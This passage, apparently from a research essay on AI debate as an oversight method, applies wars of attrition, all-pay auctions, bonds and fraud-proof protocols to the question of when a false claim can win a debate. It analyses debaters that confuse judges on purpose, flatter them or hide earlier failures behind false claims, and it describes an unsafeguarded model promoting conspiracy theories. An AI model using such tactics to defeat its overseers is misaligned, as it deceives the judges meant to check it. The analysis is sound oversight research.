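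So each side gets its way half the time. A false default has a 50% chance of reaching the judge and a 40% chance of being overturned. If a challenger contested all 1,000 claims in the earlier example, the judge would face about 500 hearings but have time for only 50. A fixed fee avoids this because a challenger compares the fee with its own gain of 80 or 20. In a war of attrition, the amount a challenger must spend to get a hearing depends on how long the opponent resists, and an opponent with more to lose resists for longer.

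The length of a fight is some evidence of who is right. Fights last 40 minutes on average when both sides have 80 at stake, as in the disputes over false claims, and 10 minutes when both have 20 at stake, as in the disputes over true ones. After 30 minutes, about 47 of the 100 disputes over false claims would still be going, compared with about 45 of the 900 over true claims. The share of disputes that are over false claims would therefore rise from 10% at the start to just over half of those remaining.

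The judge could not screen out wrong challengers by promising to hear every dispute that lasted 30 minutes. A wrong challenger that would wait up to 20 minutes for a hearing would hold out to the end once 10 minutes had passed. Knowing this, its opponent would give way at the 10-minute mark. The challenger would then be willing to wait until that mark, so its opponent would give way earlier still, and in the end immediately. Right and wrong challengers would both get their hearings after almost no wait.

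If debaters are overconfident, their stakes are no longer equal. Suppose, as before, that right sides put their chances at 95% and wrong sides at 60%, and that each knows what the other expects. A right challenger thinks it has 95 to gain from a hearing, while its opponent thinks it has 40 to lose. A wrong challenger thinks it has 60 to gain, and its opponent thinks it has 5 to lose. In both cases the challenger has more at stake, so if the side with less at stake quits at once, every challenge gets a hearing. The challenger has more at stake whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, which is also when debaters would refuse to settle if hearings were free.

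When stakes are equal, a reputation for stubbornness can decide who wins. Levin's formula for the probability that Bob quits at once then reduces to 1 − z_B/z_A, where z_A and z_B are the probabilities that Alice and Bob will never concede. If z_A is 2% and z_B is 1%, Bob quits at once half the time. If z_A is 10%, he does so 90% of the time. Training debaters under such a rule could therefore reward them for refusing to concede, whichever side they were defending.

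Being right would help a debater if it lowered the cost of holding out. Levin points out that only the ratio of prize to cost matters, so doubling a side's costs has the same effect as halving its prize. If debaters had to keep producing sound replies instead of paying a fee, and a lie was harder to defend than the truth, the wrong side would have higher costs. This advantage would disappear with obfuscated arguments, where the side that is right can't find the flaw in the other side's argument.

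The rule also doesn't encourage debaters to concede the weak parts of a claim. Gieczewski studies a contest in which a player can concede part of the prize and keep fighting for the rest. A partial concession helps the player only if it weakens the opponent's incentive to fight more than the player's own. It never helps when both sides value every part equally, as they would in a zero-sum debate.

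### Jurors who want the right verdict

A different model gives a more encouraging picture of debate. In *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017), two jurors, Lones and Moritz, take turns proposing a verdict until two proposals in a row agree. Each has private evidence about whether the defendant is guilty, and each loses some utility with every round of delay. Lones leans towards conviction and Moritz towards acquittal.

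If guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, the right verdict depends on whose evidence is stronger. Suppose Lones's evidence alone makes guilt four times as likely as innocence, while Moritz's alone makes innocence twice as likely as guilt. Together, the two sets of evidence make guilt twice as likely as innocence, so a juror who saw both would put the chance of guilt at 67%. The jurors would therefore do better if Moritz conceded first.

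Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues prove that jurors with stronger evidence hold out longer. This follows from the *single-crossing property*: a juror who prefers to hold out for some extra time would also prefer to with stronger evidence. Stronger evidence makes a juror more confident both that their verdict is correct and that the other juror has weak evidence and will soon concede.

The jurors are biased, but they still care about the truth. Lones might rate the harm of acquitting a guilty person at 1.2 and the harm of convicting an innocent one at 0.8. When biases are small, each juror would rather lose than beat an opponent with very strong evidence. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call such a juror *ambivalent*. An *intransigent* juror would rather beat any opponent who is about to concede.

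This distinction matters for whether more polarized jurors reach better verdicts. If Lones becomes more biased toward conviction, he argues harder for it and fewer guilty people go free. An ambivalent Moritz then argues harder for acquittal, because Lones is less convincing when he insists on conviction with weaker evidence. Wrongful convictions therefore also fall once the debate has gone on for a while. An intransigent Moritz gives up sooner, so wrongful convictions rise. If two otherwise identical jurors both become more biased, in opposite directions, wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both fall.

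The result depends on jurors who would accept defeat if the evidence against them were strong enough. The model excludes a juror who would want an acquittal even for a defendant known to be guilty. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues note that such a juror would behave much as in an ordinary war of attrition. A debater that earns 100 for winning, whatever the truth, is in the same position as that juror, so the result doesn't imply that AI debate should work well, even though its debaters are as polarized as possible.

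Debaters with private evidence might still hold out longer when their evidence is strong, but a reward for winning does not favor this pattern over the less useful opposite one. Either pattern would sustain itself. If debaters with strong evidence usually hold out longer, a debater with strong evidence can expect an opponent with weak evidence to quit soon, so waiting is worthwhile. If debaters with weak evidence usually held out longer, waiting would be worthwhile for them instead, because they would expect an opponent with strong evidence to quit soon.

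A developer could make debaters more like the jurors by also rewarding correct verdicts on questions with known answers. Even then, holding out would not prove that a debater believed its case. Jurors in the model sometimes keep arguing for a verdict they would no longer choose, because they can concede later and may learn from the other juror's next move.

### People in the laboratory

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) tested how people behave in wars of attrition. They ran 22 sessions with 282 participants at the University of Mannheim in 2004. In most sessions, participants played 24 rounds for a prize of 100, with a new opponent every six rounds. Each participant knew their own cost per second and the range from which the computer drew their opponent's cost, usually 2.2 to 4.4.

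In the main version, participants watched their costs rise on a clock until one of them pressed a button to quit. In a second version, they chose their quitting times in advance, and both paid for the time up to the earlier one. In a third version, an all-pay auction, they chose times in advance but each paid for the whole time they had chosen, even if they won.

Participants with higher costs quit sooner, as the theory predicts, but the difference was smaller than predicted. The theory predicts that a participant whose cost is 3.3 per second will hold out for about 18 seconds, spending 61 in total. The table compares behavior in 13 of the sessions with the theory's predictions.

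| Contest | Time people were willing to hold out | Amount the contest collected |
|---|---|---|
| War of attrition with a live clock | 18% below prediction | 21% below |
| War of attrition with times chosen in advance | 8% below (not significant) | 11% below |
| All-pay auction | 13% above (not significant) | 4% below (not significant) |

People fought less than predicted in wars of attrition, especially with a live clock. This was surprising because people had bid too much in four of the five earlier all-pay auction experiments that Hörisch and Kirchkamp list. Dislike of risk could explain part of the difference, since in theory it shortens wars of attrition, but it would not explain why the clock made people quit sooner. Hörisch and Kirchkamp don't know why the clock had this effect. Participants did not get closer to the predictions with practice. Changing opponents after every round made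 no difference either, which suggests that pairs were not cooperating to keep their costs down.

The experiment tested the equilibrium in which stakes are private and both sides follow the same strategy. It did not test whether the side with less at stake quits at once, because both participants drew their costs from the same range. The participants also had no true or false claim to defend. AI debaters might be less willing to quit than these participants. The models in the 2025 betting experiment became more confident as the debate went on, and a debater that grows more confident of winning has little reason to concede.

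## All-pay auctions: the side that spends most

In a war of attrition, a debater can watch its opponent and stop spending computing time as soon as the opponent concedes. But suppose Alice and Bob each submit a single written case on whether a software change affects billing. Each decides in advance how much computing time to spend on finding evidence and testing drafts, without knowing what the other will spend. The judge sides with the more convincing case, and neither debater gets its computing time back.

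If the side that puts in more effort always wins, the contest is an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays its own bid. Economists use this model for lobbying, research races and competition for promotions. As Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, a war of attrition differs only in what the winner pays. If Alice is prepared to spend 80 and Bob 30, Alice wins either way, but pays 30 in a war of attrition and 80 in an all-pay auction.

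### Why the bids have to be random

Suppose winning is worth 100 to Alice and 50 to Bob, and they both know this. Bob will never bid more than 50, so Alice never needs to either. But neither can settle on a fixed bid. If Bob always bid 30, Alice would bid slightly more, and Bob would do better to bid nothing. Alice could then cut her bid to almost nothing, and Bob could beat her with a small bid.

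Let V₁ be the value of winning to Alice, V₂ the value to Bob, and G₁(x) and G₂(x) the chances that Alice and Bob bid x or less. A bid of x earns Bob V₂ × G₁(x) − x on average. He will choose at random among several bids only if they are equally good. His lowest bids earn him nothing, so the others must earn nothing too, which gives

G₁(x) = x / V₂.

Alice is therefore equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 50. She can be sure of a gain of V₁ − V₂ = 50 by bidding just over 50, and in equilibrium all her bids earn the same. Setting V₁ × G₂(x) − x equal to V₁ − V₂ gives

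G₂(x) = (V₁ − V₂ + x) / V₁.

At x = 0 this is 1 − V₂/V₁, so Bob stays out half the time. When he does bid, he is equally likely to bid any amount up to 50, as Alice is. Alice wins whenever Bob stays out and half the time when he bids, or three times in four overall. Her average bid is V₂/2 = 25 and his is V₂²/(2V₁) = 12.5, so together they spend 37.5 on average. If winning is worth 100 to both, neither stays out and each bids 50 on average, so their combined spending averages the full value of the prize.

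With two bidders, this is the only equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the war of attrition with the same values, Alice won only a third of the time and the two sides together spent 67. Committing in advance makes the result more predictable and favors the side with more to gain.

### When one side can argue more cheaply

Both sides of a zero-sum debate have the same amount at stake, but a lower cost per unit of argument has the same effect as a larger prize, as in the war of attrition. Suppose the prize is 100 for both sides, and a unit of argument costs the right side 1 and the wrong side 2. More than 50 units would cost the wrong side more than the prize, so it bids as Bob did, and the right side wins three times in four. On average, the right side produces 25 units and the wrong side 12.5, so each spends 25.

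If arguing for the false answer costs k times as much as arguing for the true one, and k is at least 1, the right side wins with probability 1 − 1/(2k), and the two sides together spend V/k. When k is below 1, the sides swap roles.

| Cost of arguing for the false answer, relative to the true one | Right side wins | Total spending for a prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 25% | 50 |
| The same | 50% | 100 |
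| 1.1 times | 55% | 91 |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 67 |
| 2.5 times | 80% | 40 |
| 10 times | 95% | 10 |

If effort alone decided the verdict, the running example's judge accuracy of 0.8 would mean that arguing for a falsehood is 2.5 times as hard as arguing for the truth. The 57.6% that Carro and colleagues measured would mean it is only about 1.2 times as hard.

The cost of arguing also affects who should pay a fee. The earlier calculations valued a hearing at 80 for the right side and 20 for the wrong side. With a cost ratio of 2.5, each side spends an average of 20 on its case, so the hearing is worth 60 and 0 net of this spending. Even a small fee should deter a wrong challenger, while a right challenger would pay up to 60. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, notes more generally that the stronger side would pay up to V₁ − V₂ to enter,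 and that charging it this much would not change the bids. But if true and false answers cost the same to argue for, a hearing has no net value to either side, and any fee deters right challengers too.

With no fee, a wrong challenger could threaten a right defender with a hearing. The challenger would expect to gain nothing from the hearing, but it would lower the defender's average payoff from 100 to 60, so the defender might prefer to give up part of a true claim.

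Judges don't always reward the greater effort. Kirkegaard cites work on contests in which a side that spends e₁ against e₂ wins with probability e₁ʳ/(e₁ʳ + e₂ʳ). When r is at least 2, these contests have an equilibrium with the same average spending as the all-pay auction. At r = 2, a side that spends twice as much as its opponent wins four times in five, so the result on average spending can hold even with a fair amount of luck.

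More importantly, the all-pay auction leaves out the possibility that a judge may respond to the truth directly. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, model lawsuits in which success depends on both the defendant's actual fault and each side's effort. The justice of the outcomes depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. In the all-pay auction, which is the extreme case, effort decides everything, and the truth matters only if it changes what the debaters are willing or able to spend.

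### Reach

The cost of an argument need not rise steadily with its quality. A superficially plausible case might cost a debater very little and a thorough one a great deal. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) allows for this by giving each player its own cost for every score it could choose. In a debate, the score would be how convincing the player's case is. A player's *reach* is the highest score it could choose without a net loss if it were sure to win.

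Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol compete for a prize of 100. A score of 10 would cost Alice 70, Bob 100 and Carol 150. A player's reach is the score at which their cost equals the prize, so Bob's reach is 10, Alice's is higher and Carol's is lower. Alice can be almost certain of winning by scoring just over 10, which leaves her with about 30. Siegel proves that her average payoff in equilibrium is 30 and that Bob and Carol average zero. The three players therefore spend an average of 70 in total. The proof assumes that Bob's costs are still rising at his reach and that nobody else has the same reach, but it doesn't involve working out anyone's strategy.

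If Carol's costs are higher than Bob's at every score, she never takes part. If she is the only one defending the true answer, it then goes undefended. Opening the debate to more participants will not help if the newcomers also have higher costs at every score. But if Carol can produce low-scoring arguments at almost no cost, she does take part and sometimes wins, although her average payoff is still zero. A debater with a shallow but attractive false case could win some debates in the same way.

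Payoffs also stay the same if losers get back a fixed share of what they spent. If a losing debater got back half of its computing costs, both sides would bid more, so debating would be no more profitable for either.

Siegel's model covers several identical prizes, so it can describe disputes competing for hearing slots. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, no fixed fee could fill exactly 50 slots, because a hearing was worth 80 to each of the 100 right challengers. Suppose the developer instead gives the slots to the 50 highest bidders and keeps every bid. The right challengers would bid until they had no expected gain left, spending 50 × 80 = 4,000 in total, and wrong challengers would find it too expensive to compete. The judge would hear 50 disputes over false claims, and the developer would not need to know the right price in advance.

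As with a fixed fee, this works only if the prizes are similar and the other side cannot bid to keep a dispute out. If it could, the two sides would have equal stakes again.

### When stakes are private

Suppose each side knows only its own stake, and both stakes are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let b(v) be the bid of a side with stake v. If that side bids as though its stake were z, it beats every opponent with a stake below z, so it gains v × z − b(z) on average. For z = v to be the best choice, b′(v) must equal v, and therefore

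b(v) = v² / 2.

With stakes from 0 to 100, a side with a stake of 50 bids 12.5, and one with a stake of 90 bids 40.5. These bids equal the average amounts those sides spend in the war of attrition. In the all-pay auction, a side with a stake of 90 spends 40.5 every time, whereas in the war of attrition it usually spends less but can spend as much as 140. The two sides together spend 33 on average, and the side with more at stake always wins.

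The side with more at stake can lose when the two sides' stakes are correlated. Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, study bidders who each place either a high or a low value on winning. A high-value bidder expects its rivals to have high values too and to bid aggressively, which can make a high bid unattractive because losing bids are not refunded. When the two values are fairly close and the correlation is not too weak, a low-value bidder sometimes beats a high-value one, and no bidder expects to gain from the auction. Two copies of one AI model could easily be in this position, since they would probably make similar estimates of how much a dispute matters.

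When stakes are known, total spending falls as the stronger side's stake rises, but Kirkegaard shows that when stakes are private, a small advantage for one side makes both sides spend more. The table keeps Bob's stake (or his highest possible stake, when stakes are private) at 100 and increases Alice's. The figures for private stakes apply Kirkegaard's formula to evenly spread stakes.

| Alice's stake compared with Bob's | Total spending, stakes known | Total spending, stakes private |
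|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 33 |
| 1.1 times | 95 | 35 |
| 2 times | 75 | 43 |
| 12.3 times | 54 | 51 |
| Extremely large | close to 50 | close to 50 |

With private stakes, spending keeps rising as Alice's highest possible stake grows, until it is about 12.3 times Bob's. When stakes are known, a stronger Alice makes Bob stay out more often, while her own bids do not change. When stakes are private, Bob has to bid more to keep up with her if his stake is high, and he bids more cautiously if it is low. When the two sides start out equal, the increases outweigh the decreases.

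The reversal happens even with very little private information, as long as any stake down to zero remains possible. But it requires one side to gain strength without the other losing any. If Alice's highest stake rises from 100 to 110 while Bob's falls to 90, total spending with private stakes barely changes, from 33.3 to 32.9. With known stakes, the same change cuts it from 100 to 82. A developer who makes true claims easier to argue for can therefore expect the debaters to waste less effort if they know how hard arguing is for each other, but not necessarily if they don't.

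Unequal sides also weaken the link between stakes and winning. If Alice's stake can be as high as 200 and Bob's only 100, Alice bids the same with a stake of 80 as Bob does with 63. Bob would therefore beat her with a stake of 70.

### Is the truth cheaper to argue for?

An all-pay auction favors the truth only if true claims are easier to argue for or worth more to the debater defending them. The usual reason to expect them to be easier to argue for, given by Heckett and Conitzer (2025) in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, is that the side in the right generally has more and better arguments. But a debater free to invent evidence can use whatever would be most convincing.

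Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant talked with an AI model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checks. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, but the arguments against them were more likely to produce very large changes of mind.

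When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0. If persuasion grew in proportion to effort, the side promoting the theory would need about 2.4 times as much effort to have the same effect. The side arguing against it would then win an all-pay auction about 79% of the time. This conversion is rough because nobody argued back in these conversations. The model also wasn't rewarded for winning, as a trained debater would be, and such a reward might have led it to break the accuracy rule.

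The truth may have an advantage only where the judge already knows something. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer. Advisors arguing for the truth were more persuasive than those arguing for a wrong answer only when participants were already confident in their answers, but debate is meant for questions on which the judge has little reason to be confident. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, and it presumably takes a debater the same effort on either side.

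A debater's beliefs also affect how persuasive it is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first recorded which answers four language models favored on 145 moral and other subjective questions. All four were more persuasive when they defended the answers they favored, although another model that compared individual arguments rated the ones that went against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These questions had no established right answers. If the same pattern holds for factual questions, a model that believes a false answer will argue more persuasively for it than for the true one.

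In some cases, the false side is clearly cheaper:

- **Flaws that are hard to find.** Obfuscated arguments are the extreme case, but milder ones are probably more common. In the example of the 99 papers, Alice can label 50 as supporting her claim without reading any, while Bob may have to read them all.
- **Judges who reward length.** In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of AI judges, three of five models preferred padded answers, one was roughly neutral and one preferred shorter answers. With a judge that likes padding, a debater can buy a higher score without having better evidence.
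- **Confusion.** *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a losing debater might complicate a debate on purpose to make the result less predictable. If a wrong side could turn a judge with an accuracy of 0.8 into a coin toss, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 50%. With a prize of 100, it would pay up to 30 to do this.

The wrong side may also have more to gain. Suppose a debater's false claim hides an earlier failure, and the debater would lose reward on many other tasks if that failure were exposed. If winning is worth 200 to that debater and 100 to its opponent, the right side spends nothing half the time and wins only one debate in four.

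A developer could shift the stakes the other way by paying a bonus for winning with the true answer. A bonus of 50 on top of a prize of 100 would raise the right side's chance of winning from 50% to 67%. But the developer can pay it only on questions with known answers. If those are one in ten, and debaters can't tell which, a bonus of 50 adds only 5 to the prize on average, and the right side wins 52% of the time. Raising that to 67% would take a bonus of 500.

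In an all-pay auction, a debater that matches its opponent's effort still has only an even chance of winning. Better debate rules could limit how much extra effort helps. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and the random-draw protocol of Li and colleagues both aim to do this. Each requires a certain amount of work, but once an honest debater has done that work, its opponent cannot win simply by doing more. If effort can sway the final judge, though, the last step of the debate may become an all-pay auction again.

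## When the wrong side has more money or compute

A fixed fee or bond may not protect against a richer opponent, even though the price of a hearing doesn't depend on the opponent's resources. In the running example, any fee between 20 and 80 makes escalating worthwhile only for the right side, but that range assumes that both sides value the prize equally, feel a cost equally and can afford to pay it.

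### Four kinds of advantage

Suppose Alice wants to challenge a true claim and Bob wants to challenge a false one, in separate disputes under the same rules. A good price would stop Alice but not Bob.

Alice might gain more from winning, for instance because a win would help her in later disputes. Her resources might be cheaper, because her developer has idle computers while Bob has to rent his. She might have a larger budget and be able to pay prices Bob can't, even when a hearing would be worth more to him than it costs. Or her task might be easier, so that she can make her case in a minute while Bob has to read fifty papers to make his.

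A developer who trains both debaters and subtracts fees from their rewards can give them equal costs and budgets. It is harder to remove the advantage of a debater that gains more from winning or has an easier task. Differences in resources matter more when the debaters work for different companies or use their own computing time for escalation.

### How much inequality a price can tolerate

Suppose a unit of cost weighs r times as heavily on Bob as on Alice. At a fee of c, Bob gains q × V − r × c on average by escalating, and Alice gains (1 − q) × V − c. A fee that admits Bob and deters Alice must satisfy

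(1 − q) × V < c < q × V / r.

Such a fee exists only if r < q/(1 − q), which is 4 when the judge is right 80% of the time.

A bond tolerates more inequality. Bob loses his bond with probability 1 − q and Alice loses hers with probability q, so a separating bond b must satisfy

((1 − q)/q) × V < b < (q/(1 − q)) × V / r.

This is possible only if r < (q/(1 − q))², which is 16 in the running example. The limit is a square because Bob, being right, is both four times as likely as Alice to win the prize and a quarter as likely to lose the bond.

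| Judge accuracy | Largest r for a fee | Largest r for a bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.576 | 1.36 | 1.85 |

Carro and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.6%, at which a fee fails once costs weigh about a third more heavily on the right side. Even below these limits, the range of useful prices can be narrow. If accuracy is 0.8 and costs weigh three times as heavily on the right side (r = 3), only fees from 20 to about 27 and bonds from 25 to 133 separate the two sides.

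A larger prize has the same effect as lower costs, and the two effects multiply. If Alice's prize is three times Bob's and the same cost matters a third as much to her, the combined ratio is 9. No fee can separate them at that ratio, but any bond between 75 and 133 still can.

Bonds lose some of this advantage if disputes take a long time, because nobody can use the money in the meantime. If tying up a bond costs its owner 5% of its value, the limit in the running example falls from 16 to 13.6. As this cost grows, the bond behaves more like a fee and the limit approaches 4.

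If both sides post bonds and the winner takes the loser's, r has no limit. As before, any bond above about 33 deters Alice if she knows her chances. No bond that Bob can post deters him, because he expects to win more bonds than he loses.

The problem is different when Bob's task is harder than Alice's, because he has to do the work whatever the price of a hearing. If Alice can prepare her case for nothing, a fee can separate them only if Bob's preparation costs him less than (2q − 1) × V, or 60 in the running example. With a bond, it must cost him less than 75. If it costs more than 80, he will not challenge even if the hearing is free. Obfuscated arguments are an extreme case, since finding the flaw may take more work than anyone can do, and a discount on Bob's bond would not help.

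### Whether the right side can pay

Bob may not have enough money to post a bond that he would be willing to risk. Suppose Alice's prize is 1,000, Bob's is 100, and the judging accuracy q is 0.8. A bond has to be above 250 to deter Alice, and Bob would be willing to risk up to 400. If he has only 200, he can't challenge, even though the ratio of the prizes is 10, which is within the limit of 16. In general, the right side needs a budget of at least (1 − q)/q times the wrong side's prize. That is a quarter of the prize at an accuracy of 0.8 and two thirds of it at 0.6.

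If a hearing has a fixed price and Alice expects to lose money on it, having a larger budget does not reduce her expected loss. A larger budget becomes useful when she can start many disputes or raise the price of one.

With a bond of 100 and a budget of 1,000, Bob can contest ten claims at a time, so an opponent's eleventh false claim may go uncontested. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* finds a similar limit for a bond that pays claims against an agent. In its simulations, a bond of ten times the maximum claim covers at most about ten claims at once.

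Appeals can raise the price of a single dispute. In *Accord* (2026), a system in which jurors settle disputes, the first panel has 3 jurors and successive appeals go to panels of 7, 15 and 31. If each juror's fee is 1, the three appeals require payments of 15, 31 and 63. Nearly half of each payment is a bond that is returned when the dispute ends, but the appellant must still pay the full amount up front. A debater with 40 could pay for either of the first two appeals, but not both, and could not pay for the third. If a richer opponent won the second appeal, the debater would be unable to challenge the result.

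Where hearings go to the highest bidder, the possibility that Bob is poor can change how Alice bids. Kotowski and Li (2012) studied this effect in *On the Continuous Equilibria of Affiliated-Value, All-Pay Auctions with Private Budget Constraints*. When some bidders have limited budgets, raising a bid slightly beats both rivals who value the prize a little less and rivals who can't afford to bid more. In one of their examples, the prize is worth the average of two bidders' private estimates, and budgets are spread evenly from 8 to 75. By their formula, a bidder with an estimate of 60 and enough money bids 24, compared with 18 if nobody had a limited budget. Bidders with the highest estimates bid slightly less than they would without budget limits. In a war of attrition, limited budgets make all bidders with enough money hold out longer.

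### A bidding war between fixed budgets

In a contest with many rounds, the two sides' budgets alone can decide who wins. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game with T rounds, of which the defender must win N. In each round the defender makes a bid, which the attacker sees and can match to win the round. Only the winner of the round pays their bid.

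If the defender has a budget D and the attacker has A, the attacker can be sure of winning exactly when

A ≥ ((T − N + 1)/N) × D.

If there are 100 rounds and the defender must win 10, the attacker has to win 91 to stop it. The attacker therefore needs 91/10 = 9.1 times the defender's budget. With less than that, the defender can be sure of winning.

Suppose the defender has 100 and bids 10 in every round. To stop the defender from winning ten rounds, the attacker must win 91 of the 100 rounds, which costs 910. With less than that, the attacker runs out of money first. With 910 or more, the attacker can match bids of 10 or less and concede the rounds with higher bids. The defender can afford at most nine bids above 10, so it can't win ten rounds before the attacker has won the 91 it needs.

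The defender benefits from having more rounds than it needs to win. Doubling the number of rounds to 200 raises the budget the attacker needs from 9.1 to 19.1 times the defender's. But if the defender must win all ten rounds of a ten-round contest, an attacker with a tenth of the defender's budget can win. The richer side has the advantage only when the defender must win about half the rounds. So a debate rule that gives the right side many chances to get one objection heard is much safer than one that makes it spend its budget defending every step of an argument.

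Berger and colleagues estimate that a dispute on Arbitrum, a blockchain network, has about 50,000 rounds, and that an honest participant needs to win at most 60. The ratio of total rounds to required wins is 832, so $12 million would be enough to hold off an attacker with $10 billion. The model is deliberately pessimistic in making the defender bid first, but it assumes that winning the required rounds settles the dispute correctly. That may not hold in AI debate, where an honest debater who pays to reach a human judge could still lose the hearing.

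### Arbitrum's bonds

Arbitrum processes transactions outside Ethereum, a larger blockchain, and reports the results back to it. A report stands unless someone challenges it within about a week. Early designs for such systems assumed that one honest challenger would be enough to protect them. Donno (2024) explains in *Fraud proofs war* that one may not be enough, because an attacker who can afford enough disputes may outlast the honest challengers.

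*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute system that Arbitrum has used since February 2025. As in the prime-counting debate, the parties keep dividing a long computation until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step. Ethereum then checks that step exactly, so an honest participant who can afford to keep going always wins and gets their bonds back.

The parties divide the computation at three levels of detail. Posting a report requires a bond of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and claims at the two finer levels require 555 and 79 ETH. At the exchange rate Arbitrum used, the largest bond was worth about $9.2 million. It is this large partly because a dispute delays everyone waiting to withdraw money. With $3.4 billion on the network and a 5% annual return available elsewhere, a week's delay would cost users about $3.3 million.

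Alvarez and colleagues define the *resource ratio* as the attacker's spending on bonds and transactions divided by what the honest side must spend in response. Arbitrum proposed a ratio of 6.46, so for every $6.46 the attacker spent, the honest side would have to spend $1. The estimate assumes that transactions are unusually expensive during the attack.

A higher ratio would make attacks harder, but it requires much larger bonds. An attacker who posts ten bonds at one level can force the honest side to post ten at the next level down, where the attacker may post none. To keep the attacker's costs R times the honest side's, each bond must therefore be about R times the one below it. With a lowest bond of 1, a ratio of 10 requires bonds of 10 and 100 above it, and a ratio of 1,000 requires bonds of 1,000 and 1,000,000. Arbitrum estimates that a ratio of 1,000 would take a bond of a million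 ETH, or about $2.56 billion. The random-draw debate protocol has a similar problem with depth, since the number of runs it needs grows as ρᵈ.

Because the honest side makes only one report while an attacker may make thousands, Alvarez and colleagues suggest a bond that rises with each rival report: S for the first, 2S for the second, and so on. An attacker who posts 100 false reports would put up 5,050 × S, while the honest side would put up 101 × S even if it came last. The attacker would therefore need about 50 times as much money, before transaction costs, and this ratio grows with the size of the attack. It grows more slowly when disputes have several levels. For N false reports, the honest side's advantage is proportional to N with one level, the square root of N with two and the fourth root of N with three. When N is 10,000, those terms are 10,000, 100 and 10.

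Large bonds would exclude most people if they had to act alone, but Arbitrum lets people who disagree with a report pool their money to challenge it. They don't have to trust one another, because each report commits its author to the whole history of the computation. There is only one correct way to defend a true report, so anyone can take over if the first defender stops.

### Dave: cheaper defense, longer disputes

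Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, object that BoLD still lets a rich enough attacker win. They calculate that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's resources could exhaust those resources and possibly take all the money on the network. Their protocol, also called Dave, matches the false reports against one another in a tournament.

In a simple knockout tournament with a million false reports and one true one, the true report plays only 20 matches, because the false ones eliminate each other. Doubling the number of false reports doubles the attacker's cost but adds only one match for the defender. Dave uses small groups instead of pairs. It eliminates a report only after repeated losses (21 in the recommended version), because an honest participant may miss a deadline through no fault of their own.

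The table shows Nehab and colleagues' estimates for an attack that costs 3 million ETH. PRT is an earlier tournament by Nehab and Teixeira.

| Protocol | Defender's bond | Defender's other expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD with three levels | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD with one level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| PRT with one level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |

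Defense can be expensive even when the bond is small. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a later summary, estimates that the bond in the Optimism network's protocol is only 0.08 ETH, but that resisting a million-ETH attack would cost the defender just as much as the attacker. Dave is cheap to defend because the defender faces only a few opponents at a time.

Victor Shoup replied in defense of BoLD in a post on Arbitrum's research forum (Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*). He agrees that defending a report is cheaper in Dave, where the cost grows with the logarithm of the attacker's budget, than in one-level BoLD, where it grows with the square root. But he objects that Dave lets an attacker delay results for too little money. A single false report, with a bond of 3 ETH, can hold up a result for an extra 1.75 days. He estimates that this delay would cost users about 200 ETH if they all wanted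 to withdraw their money at once. In a typical week it would cost them only 1.4 ETH, but delaying one of the largest recent withdrawals would cost 24 ETH.

Shoup also shows how to choose a bond when one defender has to answer every false report. An attacker with a budget T can post T/B false reports at a bond of B each. If answering a report costs P, the defender needs

C = (T/B) × P + B,

which is smallest when B = √(T × P). A small bond allows too many false reports, and a large one makes the defender's own bond too expensive. With a T of 10,000 and a P of 1, the best bond is 100 and the defender needs 200, a fiftieth of the attacker's budget.

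In Shoup's post, the defender can also stop answering false reports one by one and prove the whole result instead. He estimates that this costs about 0.8 ETH regardless of the number of reports, so with a bond of 0.16 ETH the defender never needs more than about 1.8 ETH. Similarly, a debater facing dozens of objections to one claim could ask for a single thorough review or, if the claim is mathematical, supply a proof that a computer can check.

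### When only a person can settle the dispute

The blockchain protocols depend on a referee that is always right, and tournaments are the most vulnerable to a referee's mistakes. A debater with the true answer would survive a 20-round knockout only about 1% of the time if it won each hearing with probability 0.8. Allowing each side 21 losses, as Dave does, would make the outcome much more reliable if the judge's errors were independent. A dispute between two answers would then take about 26 hearings on average.

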